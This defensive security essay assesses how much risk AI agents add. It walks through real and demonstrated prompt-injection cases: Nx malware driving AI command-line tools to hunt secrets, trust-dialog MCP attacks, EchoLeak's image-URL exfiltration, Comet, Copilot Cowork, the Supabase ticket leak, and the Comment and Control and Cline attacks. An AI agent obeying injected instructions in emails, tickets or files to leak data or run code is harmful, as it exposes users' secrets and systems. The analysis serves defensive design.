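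Agents also hold tokens, which are strings of characters that programs use in place of passwords. If an agent keeps the token for its owner's cloud storage in an ordinary file, any program running as the owner can copy that file, so the cloud storage is already in B and an attack on the agent adds nothing. Installing the agent did add risk, because the token was not there before. If the agent's maker keeps the token on its own servers instead, a program on the laptop may be able to reach the cloud storage only by giving the agent orders, and the storage is then part of the gain.

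AppleInsider's *AI agents plus terminal access equals a macOS security mess* correctly warns that malicious code run through an agent gets the user's privileges, including access to saved credentials and open sessions. But malicious code that the user runs without an agent gets most of the same access. The agent adds more risk if the code would not have run without it.

### The Nx compromise

Malware could also use an agent to search for valuable files. There is good evidence on how much this helped in one large attack on Nx, a set of tools for building software with about 6 million installs a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers put malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, where they stayed for four hours.

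Strumpflohner, writing for the Nx team in *S1ngularity*, explains how the attackers got that far. They began by opening a pull request. An automated check on pull request titles ran with the project's own rights, and a flaw in it caused text in a title to run as commands. From there, the attackers obtained the token that Nx used to publish packages. The check was a confused deputy with no AI in it, and it let people who could only propose changes run code on the machines of anyone who installed the new versions.

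The malware searched each machine for tokens and other secrets and posted them to public repositories under the victim's GitHub account. It also ran any AI command-line tools it found (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q) and prompted them to look for more files worth stealing. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports the results of these two methods separately, using data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets leaked.

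About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Some tools were badly configured or had run out of credit, and Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time. Almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it stays inside the project folder by default. In many other cases, the AI searched only the Nx folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI tools got data out in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the more than 20,000 files they produced, which was less than 5 percent of the over 2,000 in the whole leak.

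Even those secrets were probably in B, because the malware was running as the user and could have opened the same files, and an ordinary search program could have looked for likely file names. The AI tools made the search easier to write, since a few sentences replaced a program. According to Wiz, using AI also makes malware more flexible and possibly harder to detect, but less consistent. In this attack, the AI tools were clearly less reliable than a search program would have been. The attackers reworded their instructions twice, and one new wording led to refusals.

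GitHub's command-line program was far more useful to the attackers. The malware sent data out only from machines where that program was installed and could create a repository on the victim's account. The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, and Wiz found thousands of working credentials in them. This second stage needed no AI tool and lasted well beyond the four hours. Almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them, and the share fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub canceled tokens in bulk.

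Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* lists QuietVault, apparently Google's name for the same malware, among examples of AI-powered malware. The label is accurate, but it could make readers think AI did most of the damage. However, the figures come from the tools of August 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so a similar attack today might find more, unless the agents also refused more often.

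Before the attack on Nx, anyone who got into the repository could publish to all of Nx's users, so a committer who tricked a maintainer's agent into publishing a package would have gained nothing new. In response to the attack, the Nx team began requiring a person to approve each release with a second proof of identity. If the same trick could get past that approval, a committer would gain a lot from it, because access to the repository is no longer enough to publish.

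### Four attackers before and after

The table applies the comparison to four attackers. In these cases, the committer's colleague uses a coding agent that can run commands, a second agent reviews pull requests using the project's rights, and the email sender's recipient has an assistant that can search the mailbox and send messages. Each entry under A is in addition to what the attacker already had.

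| Attacker | B: before the attack | A: added if the attack works | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committer | Run code on a colleague's machine at the next build | Run code there when the agent reads the planted text | No new outcome, but perhaps an earlier start or less chance of discovery |
| Author of a pull request | Show code to the project, and run it on a test server if the project allows this | Use the reviewing agent's rights, for example to read the project's secrets | Those rights, except any that the test server already gave |
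| Program running under the user's account | Open most of the user's files and copy the tokens stored in them | Open protected folders and use accounts that only the agent can reach | Those folders and accounts, and perhaps an easier search of the rest |
| Sender of an email | Ask a person for something, and occasionally get it | Search the mailbox and send messages from the user's account | Private mail and use of the account, with no decision by the user |

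## Coding agents in folders the user has trusted

When a developer opens a software project with a coding agent, some of the project's files can make programs run on the developer's machine, even if the person who wrote them has no other access to it. Makers of coding agents therefore ask users whether they trust a project's folder before the agent starts work. Anthropic considers whatever a project does after the user agrees to be outside the threat model of its agent, Claude Code. Security companies that have reported such attacks mostly accept that this position is consistent, but they argue that users don't know what they are agreeing to.

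This dispute is harder to settle than Chen's case of the administrator and the registry. Someone who writes a project's files can often run code on a developer's machine anyway, through the build script, but only if the developer builds the project.

### How editors came to ask about trust

In 2021, before coding agents did the same, Microsoft's VS Code began asking users who opened a folder whether they trusted its authors. Writing for the VS Code team, Dias (2021) explained in *Workspace Trust* that a project can run code in ways users don't expect. For example, the editor may load a malicious copy of a linter, a program that checks code for mistakes, from the project itself.

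The team had previously added a separate warning each time someone reported a new danger. Users got several slightly different prompts, none of which covered the whole project, and Dias calls this a losing battle. The team then tried a single unobtrusive notice that people could answer at any time. Most ignored it, and in user studies people spent their time trying to fix an editor they thought they had broken. The team settled on a dialog that appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder. Anyone who answered no got Restricted Mode, which lets people read and edit files but turns off features that might run the project's code.

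Users could also trust a parent folder and every project inside it. Dias trusted one folder for code from Microsoft and kept a second, untrusted folder for everything else. Someone who works this way trusts projects before downloading them, based on where the code comes from and not on what it contains.

### The case for the vendors

"To contribute to a project, you inherently need to trust its authors," Dias writes, because installing, building, testing and debugging it all run its code. If an agent starts a program that the project's files specify, the author gains no more than a committer can already get through the build script.

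The agent's maker also can't tell a harmful program from a useful one. Teams include programs in a project so that everyone working on it has the same tools. The user is more likely to know whether the files came from an employer or a stranger. Asking the user about each program separately would bring back the repeated prompts that the VS Code team gave up.

Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code team member blames user trust decisions in repo based attacks* (2026) reports a similar defense from February. The team member argued that users who trust a malicious project would be vulnerable even if the editor stopped running the project's tasks automatically.

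The earlier fixes to Claude Code mostly fit this position, because Anthropic has treated some attacks that happen without the user's agreement as flaws. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by the security company Adversa AI, lists two examples. In October 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let a project's programs start before the trust dialog appeared. In March 2026, it fixed another that let a project's settings skip the dialog.

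### What happens after the user agrees

The programs in Adversa AI's report are MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that provides those tools. Some of these servers run on the developer's machine, and a project's files can specify which ones to start.

Adversa AI made a harmless test project whose server opened the calculator. It tried the project with four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started the server as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. "Yes" was already selected in every dialog, so pressing Enter was enough. A malicious server could have read the user's files anywhere on the machine, including saved passwords and other projects.

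The dialogs gave users different amounts of information:

| Agent | Does the dialog mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

In the main attack on Claude Code, the server started before the language model did anything, so the attack was not a prompt injection. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped it.

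Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog warned that a project's servers could run code and let users trust the folder with the servers turned off. The newer, less detailed dialog asked whether the user had created the project or trusted it, and said Claude Code would be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". Anthropic declined Adversa AI's report and, according to Adversa AI's summary, replied that agreeing to trust the folder "constitutes consent to the full project configuration".

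Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a remote code execution (RCE) attack on an open-source maintainer who has trusted only the folder holding their own project. Months later, a stranger submits a pull request, and the maintainer loads the stranger's version of the files into the same folder to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, a program specified in the stranger's files runs before the maintainer has typed anything. In Immersive Labs' test, this happened even when the user had not signed in.

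Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". It wrote that trust in a folder also covers "content subsequently checked out into it, including other branches". A branch is a separate version of a project's files, and a pull request normally arrives as one. Anthropic added that VS Code treats trust the same way, and that a malicious pull request is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

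As another safeguard, Claude Code prompts the user for approval in interactive sessions before using a project's servers, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Immersive Labs reported seeing no such prompt. Anthropic may have changed the program since then, or the project may have approved its own server. Adversa AI found that a project's settings could give this approval, and Anthropic's documentation rules this out only in folders the user has not yet trusted.

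### Opening a project compared with building it

The vendors' case depends on the second premise of the argument from existing access, that the author of a malicious project could already run code on the developer's machine. But copying a project onto a machine does not run it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* makes this distinction for automated servers, where fetching a stranger's code does no harm until a later step builds or tests it. Likewise, a developer can read a project in a plain text editor and then delete it without running any of its code. The project's author can't run code on that developer's machine unless an agent starts a program when the developer opens the folder.

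Suppose 100 developers download a malicious project, open it with an agent and agree to trust the folder. If 80 of them would have built the project anyway, the agent accounts for 20 of the 100 successful attacks. For the other 80, it only makes the attack happen sooner, although a few might have noticed something wrong before building.

The vendors could tell anyone still deciding about a project to refuse to trust it, which works for someone who only wants to read the files. But a developer who wants an agent's help reviewing them has to trust the project first. Immersive Labs points out that a user who refuses can't use Claude Code in the folder at all, and according to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, Restricted Mode turns off agents too. The same documentation advises users to keep a project in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed it for malicious content.

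Running the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with nothing valuable on it would greatly reduce what a malicious project could reach, but it takes more effort than pressing Enter to trust the folder. Anthropic recommends virtual machines for running scripts when people work with untrusted content.

VS Code has made it easier to put off deciding whether to trust a folder. Visual Studio Code (2026) announced in June that users could browse new folders safely in Restricted Mode. New folders now open in that mode by default, with a banner instead of the dialog, and GitHub (2026) describes this as browsing first and trusting the folder "when ready". The design is close to the quiet one that Dias's team abandoned in 2021, although a banner is harder to miss than an icon. Zed's *Worktree Trust* describes a similar mode that keeps the Zed editor from applying a project's settings and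 tasks.

Anthropic's comparison with VS Code was therefore only partly right by August. Both programs extend trust in a folder to any branch the user later loads into it, but VS Code no longer asked users to decide whether to trust a new folder before they had looked inside.

### A stranger's pull request

In Immersive Labs' example, the maintainer trusts a project that the stranger has no right to change. Immersive Labs argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone submits to it. VS Code's documentation seems to support this. Its advice is to trust a folder if you trust the project's "authors and maintainers", a group that would hardly include someone whose first contribution is still waiting for review.

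GitHub already separates the two kinds of trust on its servers. A stranger normally submits changes as a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Apache's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* explains that the usual automated checks on such a pull request run without the project's secrets and can only read the repository. Project owners can also set up checks with more privileges, and attackers have repeatedly exploited those that ran code from a fork.

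In June 2026, GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code to block the most common forms of this mistake, though owners can opt out. Pull requests from branches inside the repository work as before, so the new rule treats committers differently from strangers.

Anthropic could reply that the maintainer chose to load the stranger's code, whereas an automated server fetches it without anyone deciding to. The stranger may also gain little by attacking the maintainer's agent, because the maintainer may already be exposed in other ways. If the maintainer runs the stranger's tests on their own machine before reading them, the stranger can already execute code there. If the maintainer has trusted the folder in VS Code, a malicious linter in the pull request might run without any agent.

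A more careful maintainer reads the changes before running anything, and might well open an agent to help. The agent then starts the stranger's program before the maintainer can reject it. The second premise is false for this maintainer, because without the agent, the review would probably have kept the stranger's code from running.

Immersive Labs suggests that when the user trusts a folder, the agent record a fingerprint of every file that can start a program. If one of those files changed, the agent would name it and ask the user to trust the folder again. Immersive Labs admits that legitimate changes would also cause prompts and that some people would click through them. The burden still seems small for projects that seldom change these files, and the prompt would appear when the maintainer's earlier decision is least informative.

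### Servers where nobody sees a dialog

Many projects run a coding agent automatically on a server, for example to review each new pull request. No user is there to answer a trust dialog, so none appears. Adversa AI tested this setup on its own repository and showed that Claude Code started the project's MCP server without anyone's approval, and that the MCP server could send out a secret the researchers had planted.

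Google treated a similar problem in Gemini CLI as a serious flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Gemini CLI automatically trusted any folder when it ran without a user. Google changed this in April 2026 so that someone has to trust the folder explicitly. The entry, which also covers a second flaw, has a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

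Anthropic eventually reached a similar conclusion. *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in the official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub's servers. Someone who opened a pull request could run code there and reach the project's secrets once a person with sufficient rights started the agent. Tenable reported the flaw in February. A bot closed the report the next day as a configuration issue, but Anthropic reopened it when Tenable objected, later rated the flaw medium severity, and had released a fix by March 24.

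OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 5.3. That score is hard to compare with Google's 10.0 because the two use different versions of CVSS and Google's covers two flaws. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, the tool now replaces the agent settings in a pull request with those from the branch that the pull request would change. So on GitHub's servers, Anthropic does distinguish between trusting a project and trusting a stranger's proposed changes to it.

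This is consistent with Anthropic's view of consent, since no user on the server had agreed to anything. But the stranger's gain does not depend on whether anyone had agreed, because the flawed tool let the stranger run code where the secrets were, while an ordinary check might let them run code on a server that holds no secrets.

Adversa AI's May report still describes the official tool as open to this attack, although Tenable found in March that the fix seemed to work. Some projects may have kept using an older version. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code still loads a project's servers without asking when it runs without a user. Anyone building their own automated system around it therefore has to keep unreviewed pull requests away from the agent or turn off the project's servers.

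### What the user agreed to

A trust dialog uses the user's informed consent as a security boundary. Once the user agrees, the dialog does not limit what the project's programs can do, so the protection depends on the user understanding the question.

Anthropic accepted this point in September 2025, when Claude Code's trust dialog asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396* (2025) reproduces an advisory acknowledging that the question did not clearly tell users that a yes would let Claude Code execute files without asking again. Anthropic reworded the dialog. The flaw has a severity of 8.7 out of 10, although the advisory describes only an unclear warning. This makes it hard to argue that an unclear trust dialog can never be a vulnerability.

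The version that Adversa AI tested did mention executing files. Adversa AI considers this inadequate because "here" suggests that the effects stay inside the folder, while an MCP server can read files elsewhere on the machine. Build scripts can do this too, as most developers know, which is a reasonable defense of the wording for experienced programmers but a weaker one for people who use a coding agent because they can't program.

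Adversa AI also found that Claude Code gave a stronger warning when a project tried to turn on a setting that lets the model act without asking for approval. A second dialog appeared in red, with "No, exit" already selected. No second dialog appeared when a project approved its own MCP servers, even though those servers could run without any decision by the model.

Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the program, and that extra protection for one doesn't mean the other lacks a boundary. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why users should get less warning about a program that starts immediately.

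Vendors also split in July 2026 over Wiz's *GhostApproval*, which reported that coding assistants could change a sensitive file after the user had approved a harmless-looking edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem, two other companies acknowledged the report without announcing a fix, and Anthropic said the problem was outside its threat model. Anthropic later told Wiz that an internal review had led it to release its own warning on February 5, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists a later version of Claude Code as affected, so the two accounts do not fully agree. Even so, Anthropic evidently thought an accurate prompt was worth having in a case it considered the user's responsibility.

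Better dialogs would help only somewhat. Gemini CLI lists a project's servers by name, but the project's author chooses the names and can give a malicious server the name of a well-known tool. Adversa AI believes developers click through trust dialogs dozens of times a week, but it did not measure this or test how people respond to different wording. The VS Code team's experience suggests that more prompts can make things worse.

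Consent affects who is responsible for an attack more than what the attacker can do. A malicious server can do the same things whether the dialog was clear or vague, so clearer wording reduces the risk only if it leads some people to refuse or to look at the files first. The agent could therefore add risk even if Anthropic is right that an attack crosses no security boundary.

### Which attackers gain something

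The argument from existing access holds for a committer whose colleagues regularly build the project, though an attack through the agent might differ in timing and visibility. It also holds for the author of a public project that a developer has already decided to install. In both cases the developers were going to run the author's code anyway, so the argument does not depend on how a dialog is worded.

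The argument fails when someone opens a project only to look at it, or when a maintainer would have read a stranger's pull request before running it. How much the attacker gains in these cases depends on the victim's habits, and there seem to be no good figures on how many developers read unfamiliar code before they run it. The argument fails most clearly when a pull request is handled by an agent on a server with access to secrets that ordinary checks don't have, because the pull request's author could not have reached those secrets by waiting for the next build.

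All of these attackers need to get a file into the folder where the agent works. Someone who can only open an issue or send a support ticket usually can't do that, and has to get the model to follow instructions in the text they submit.

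## Emails, web pages, documents and tickets written by strangers

Content authors, such as people who email a stranger or file a support ticket, often have no account with the recipient's company. The argument from existing access is usually weakest for them because they start with so little access. An agent may still give them little, depending on what it can reach and whether it has either a tool that can do damage directly or an outbound channel, meaning any route by which data it has read can get to an outsider.

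Nearly all the attacks described here are demonstrations by security researchers. The exception is a real attack by an unknown person on users of the coding agent Cline in February 2026.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the company data they can open, including their mailbox, stored files and Teams chats. Although only employees can use it, the research group Aim Labs found that an outsider could get data out of it by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked.

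The attack started only when the employee later asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the stranger's email along with the company's own material. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many ordinary office topics. Copilot then followed the email's instructions, picking sensitive information out of its context and putting it into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out.

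Microsoft had defenses against each step. It filtered incoming text for injected instructions, but the filter missed this email, which read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognize every way of writing one. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that fetched content from other sites on request.

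Aim Labs calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the employee does not have to click on anything, but they do have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

Before the attack, the sender could only write to the employee and hope for a helpful reply. With it, the sender could get anything in Copilot's context, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had just retrieved. This is a large gain, but it doesn't include everything the employee can open. An employee who had asked only about the vacation policy might have leaked little more than the policy. But the sender could write to every employee, and Ravia says no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack.

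Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The public learned of it in June. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, Information Security Buzz reported. RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) also found no sign that anyone had used the attack outside tests.

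Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack that criminals could have used against an application of this kind, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Hiding data in a web address was an old trick, but EchoLeak seems to have been the first attack on a major product that any outsider could start by email and that needed no click.

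Researchers have found other leaks in Copilot since then. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) describes one, made public in June, that let an attacker steal emails, security codes and files after the victim clicked a link. The security company Varonis called it critical, but Microsoft rated it medium, at 6.5, because the victim had to click. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another leak that used a specially written link. Varonis found the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in August.

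Microsoft's severity table for AI flaws also lowers the rating when the victim has to click something. That is reasonable as a guide to how many people an attack will catch, but needing a click doesn't reduce what the attacker gains from each victim. An attacker who persuades an employee to click an ordinary link gets only a visit to a web page, and the employee would still have to type in a password or download something before any harm was done.

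### Web pages and invitations opened by a browser agent

A web page can run programs in a visitor's browser, but the browser stops them from reading the visitor's files or other websites. Someone who only posts a comment on the page normally can't run any programs there. A browser agent weakens these limits because it reads the page and can also open the user's other tabs and accounts.

Perplexity's Comet browser has a built-in agent. In 2025 the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that a Reddit post could direct Comet to pages in the user's other tabs when the user asked for a summary of the thread. According to Willison, Comet gave the page's text to the model without separating it from the user's request. The writer of the post could have used this to reach the user's email.

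A later attack on Comet reached files on the user's computer. Researchers at Zenity Labs sent a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions, and the attack began when the user asked Comet to handle the invitation. Comet looked through folders, opened sensitive files and sent their contents to an outside server by including them in the address of a page it visited. The Decoder describes a second version in which Comet opened the user's 1Password account, where the user was already signed in, and copied passwords. The researchers say that instructions on a website or in an email would work just as well.

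Without the agent, the sender of an invitation could put an event on someone's calendar, perhaps with a link in it. The attack gave the sender that person's private files and possibly the passwords to all their other accounts, one of the largest gains in any of these cases.

Zenity Labs reported the file attack in October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could not open local files. Zenity Labs had confirmed by February 13, 2026, that the fix worked. A fix like this is more dependable than training the model to ignore suspicious text, because it works even if the model is completely fooled. However, it protects only files, so a password manager that opens as a website needs some other protection, such as locking when the user is away. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, Zenity Labs found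 flaws in several AI browsers besides Comet.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, its own open-source tool for building and trying out agents. If a browsing agent opened a malicious page, the page could reach an MCP connection on the same machine and, rather than steal data, start any program there. The page's author, who could otherwise only write text, could then run code, and would gain everything a committer gains by editing a build script. AutoGen Studio is meant for prototypes, so the flaw probably exposed far fewer people than one in a popular browser would.

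### A document in an office assistant

Copilot Cowork is a version of Microsoft's assistant that carries out longer jobs, using the permissions of the person who assigns them. Users can give it a skill file, a document that explains how to do a certain kind of task, and they often find these files online. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how someone who writes such a file could steal documents from whoever uploads it.

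In PromptArmor's test, the injection was five lines of an 81-line file. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's recent files and put them in a Teams message to the user. Anyone with the links could download the files without signing in. When the user opened the message, it loaded images from the attacker's website and sent the links to that site.

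According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. It did not ask when the message was going to the user, presumably because such messages seem harmless. Willison (2026) points out that the problem was how the messages were displayed, because images in them could carry data to an outsider. The user could see Cowork's list of completed actions, but the list did not show what the message contained.

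The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, but five trials of one injection are too few to estimate how often other injections would succeed. Cowork normally switched between two of Anthropic's models. When PromptArmor chose the more advanced one, Claude Opus 4.7, the agent searched more thoroughly and therefore leaked more documents. A more capable model may be harder to fool, but it can also do more for the attacker if an injection succeeds.

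A user chooses a skill file and gives it to the agent as instructions, much as a developer chooses to trust a project's folder, so whoever wrote it is not quite in the position of someone who sends an unexpected email. A vendor could argue that the user accepted the risk, but that argument seems weaker for a skill file than for a build script, because someone who uploads a page of advice on writing weekly summaries has little reason to think it could expose their files. Without an agent, the page could only have misled the person reading it.

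PromptArmor attributes the leak to the product's design rather than a particular bug, and it reported a separate flaw to Microsoft privately. It suggests that administrators block downloads of the company's SharePoint files. This setting is a major inconvenience because users can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word. PromptArmor also warns that scheduled tasks would let an injection run every week with nobody watching.

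### A support ticket in a company's database

Supabase provides databases for websites and apps. In the summer of 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a developer who had connected the coding agent Cursor to a Supabase database through an MCP server. The database held customers' support tickets as well as private records.

A customer could write a ticket and read the replies. The database's access rules (row-level security) kept customers from seeing anything else, but the agent, Cursor, used a database account that was exempt from those rules (Willison, 2025). When the developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, it read one that contained instructions, fetched private records and wrote them into that ticket, where the customer could read them. Cursor did not have to contact an outside website, because the support system already carried messages between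 the company and its customers.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replied that none of the company's customers had reported a leak of this kind. It also objected that the company's server does not bypass the database's access rules, which "remain fully enforced", although the server may run with higher privileges. This is accurate but does not reduce what the attacking customer gained, because the rules applied to the customer but not to the account that the agent used on the customer's behalf.

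Supabase accepted that the danger was real. It had tried surrounding database results with warnings telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them, and it reports that such measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to live customer data. Many people who build software by describing it to an AI have only a live database, as the same article admits, and they are probably also the least likely to read advice about database security.

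A more practical measure is read-only mode, which Supabase recommends turning on by default. In this mode, the agent uses a database account that can't change anything. This would have stopped the demonstration, since the agent could not have written the private records into the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode, and rightly so, because an agent that can read private records may have another tool for sending them out.

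### Issues and pull requests

On sites that host software projects, anyone with a free account can usually open an issue, which is a public bug report or request for a change. The agents that projects run on their servers often read new issues and pull requests, and the secrets they can access may include the key to a paid AI model account.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, described an attack on such agents called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against tools from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case, text in an issue or pull request led the agent to find secrets on the server and publish them on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. A stolen AI key would let the attacker run up charges on the project's account.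 GitHub tokens could be more useful to the attacker, depending on the permissions the project gave them.

ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), which reproduces Guan's account, stresses that the attacker often doesn't have to wait for a victim to act, because opening an issue can start the agent automatically. GitHub's Copilot agent was a partial exception, because someone on the project had to assign the issue to it. That person saw a harmless request, because GitHub does not display the part of the text that contained the attacker's instructions.

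GitHub had put three extra safeguards around its agent. It withheld secrets from the commands the agent ran, checked proposed changes for anything that looked like a secret, and limited which websites the agent could contact. Guan got past all three. The website limit could not have stopped this kind of leak, because the agent has to contact GitHub to do its job.

The three companies confirmed the problem but responded to it differently:

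- Anthropic rated it critical, with a score of 9.4, and paid a $100 reward. It said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked one command that the attack had used.
- Google paid $1,337 and added more warnings to the agent's instructions.
- GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that was not a significant risk. It reopened the report after Guan showed that one of its own filters was there to prevent exactly this, then paid $500 and called the problem a known limitation of the design.

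Guan complains that none of this changes what the agents can do. Blocking one command leaves others that give the same result, and Google's agent still has the same tools. He recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its task requires. For example, an agent that reviews code for security flaws may not need to run commands.

The July 2026 attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, required more access. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attacker had to be able to use one of a company's projects, as a contractor might. The attacker hid instructions in a pull request's description. When a colleague asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent used the colleague's permissions to open a second project, copied confidential pages from it, and posted them on the pull request.

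The attacker's gain in this case is whatever the reviewer can open and the attacker can't. That would be close to nothing in a small company where everyone can see every project, but it could be a great deal in a large company if the reviewer is a senior engineer who reviews code for many teams.

Microsoft already had a partial defense called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model treat it as data. *Invisible Ink* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure DevOps software applied spotlighting to text from wiki pages but not to pull request descriptions. Microsoft acknowledged and assessed the report. Extending spotlighting to the descriptions would make the attack harder, but the researchers, from Manifold Security, say that spotlighting does not eliminate the risk.

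### The attack on Cline's users

Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort new issues. On February 9, 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan revealed that anyone who could open an issue could use the bot to attack the project. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the attack combined a prompt injection with two weaknesses unrelated to AI, one in how GitHub's automated jobs share stored files and the other in how the project handled its credentials. This combination gave an attacker a way to get the token for publishing new versions of Cline.

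On February 17, someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. For the next eight hours, developers who installed or updated the program also got OpenClaw, an agent with full access to their machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of affected people may be lower than the title suggests, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times. The damage could easily have been worse, since OpenClaw is a real product that many people install on purpose, and the attacker could have chosen a program that steals passwords.

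According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker opened an issue containing an injection on January 28, and Cline's developers removed the vulnerable bot about half an hour after Khan's post. The attacker therefore probably got the token before the fix, and it was still valid a week later. Snyk gives a slightly different account, in which the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan revealed it. Khan had emailed the developers, most recently on February 7, and got no answer. According to his statement in the AI Incident Database, he had tested the attack only on a copy of the project.

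The attacker started out able to open an issue and ended up able to put software on thousands of other people's computers. The bot was only one step in the attack. The attackers who compromised Nx gained similar publishing rights without AI, but they relied on an unusual programming mistake. The attack on Cline used the bot's normal function, which was to read whatever strangers wrote.

### The lethal trifecta

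In 2025, Simon Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

1. The agent can access private data.
2. It reads content that an attacker may have written.
3. It has some way to send data out.

All of the leaks described here meet these conditions. Copilot, for example, could search company files, read email from outsiders and display images that the browser would load. A designer can use the conditions as a test without knowing how well the model resists injections, because an injected instruction can't cause a leak if any condition is missing.

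The third condition is the hardest to check because the data often left through something other than a tool for sending it. It left through an image in EchoLeak, a reply to a customer in the Supabase case, and a message to the user's own account in Copilot Cowork. An engineer who listed only the agent's tools for contacting outsiders would have missed all three.

Designers may still have to concentrate on the third condition, a way for data to get out. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* points out that the various Microsoft 365 Copilots meet the first two by default, because they are built to search a person's mail and documents, some of which come from strangers. That leaves the third condition as the one Microsoft can control.

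To assess how much risk an attack adds, the first condition should be narrowed slightly to data that the person who wrote the injected text cannot already read. In the Azure DevOps case, the reviewer could read the copied pages but the author of the pull request could not, so the author gained something. If the author could already have read them, the agent would still have literally met all three conditions, but the attack would have added nothing.

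### Harm without a leak

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still be dangerous. To delete a record or change a payment, an attacker needs only an agent that reads their text and has a tool for changing something the attacker couldn't change themselves.

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and keeps their bank details up to date. The agent can't send messages or open websites. A stranger sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier and contains an instruction to replace the supplier's account number. If the agent follows the instruction, the company's next payment to that supplier goes to the stranger. Closing the agent's outbound channels doesn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't require any private data to leave the company.

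AutoJack is a real example because the harm begins when the page starts a program on the user's machine. The last stage of the Cline attack is another. The attacker used a stolen token to get into the publishing system, but most victims were harmed by the software they installed, not by a leak of their data.

Supabase says it introduced read-only mode because most people's greatest fear is that a model will delete or change their data. Read-only mode does not prevent data theft. Removing an outbound channel does, but an attacker could still change the data. An agent that handles both private data and payments needs some protection against both theft and unwanted changes. For payments, the simplest protection is probably to have a person call the supplier to confirm any new account number.

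### When the author gains little

The least worrying case is an agent that summarizes public web pages for a user who is not signed in to anything, and whose only tool fetches pages. Someone who writes a page can inject an instruction that makes the summary false or silly. But they could also have put a false statement on the page itself, and the agent would probably have repeated it.

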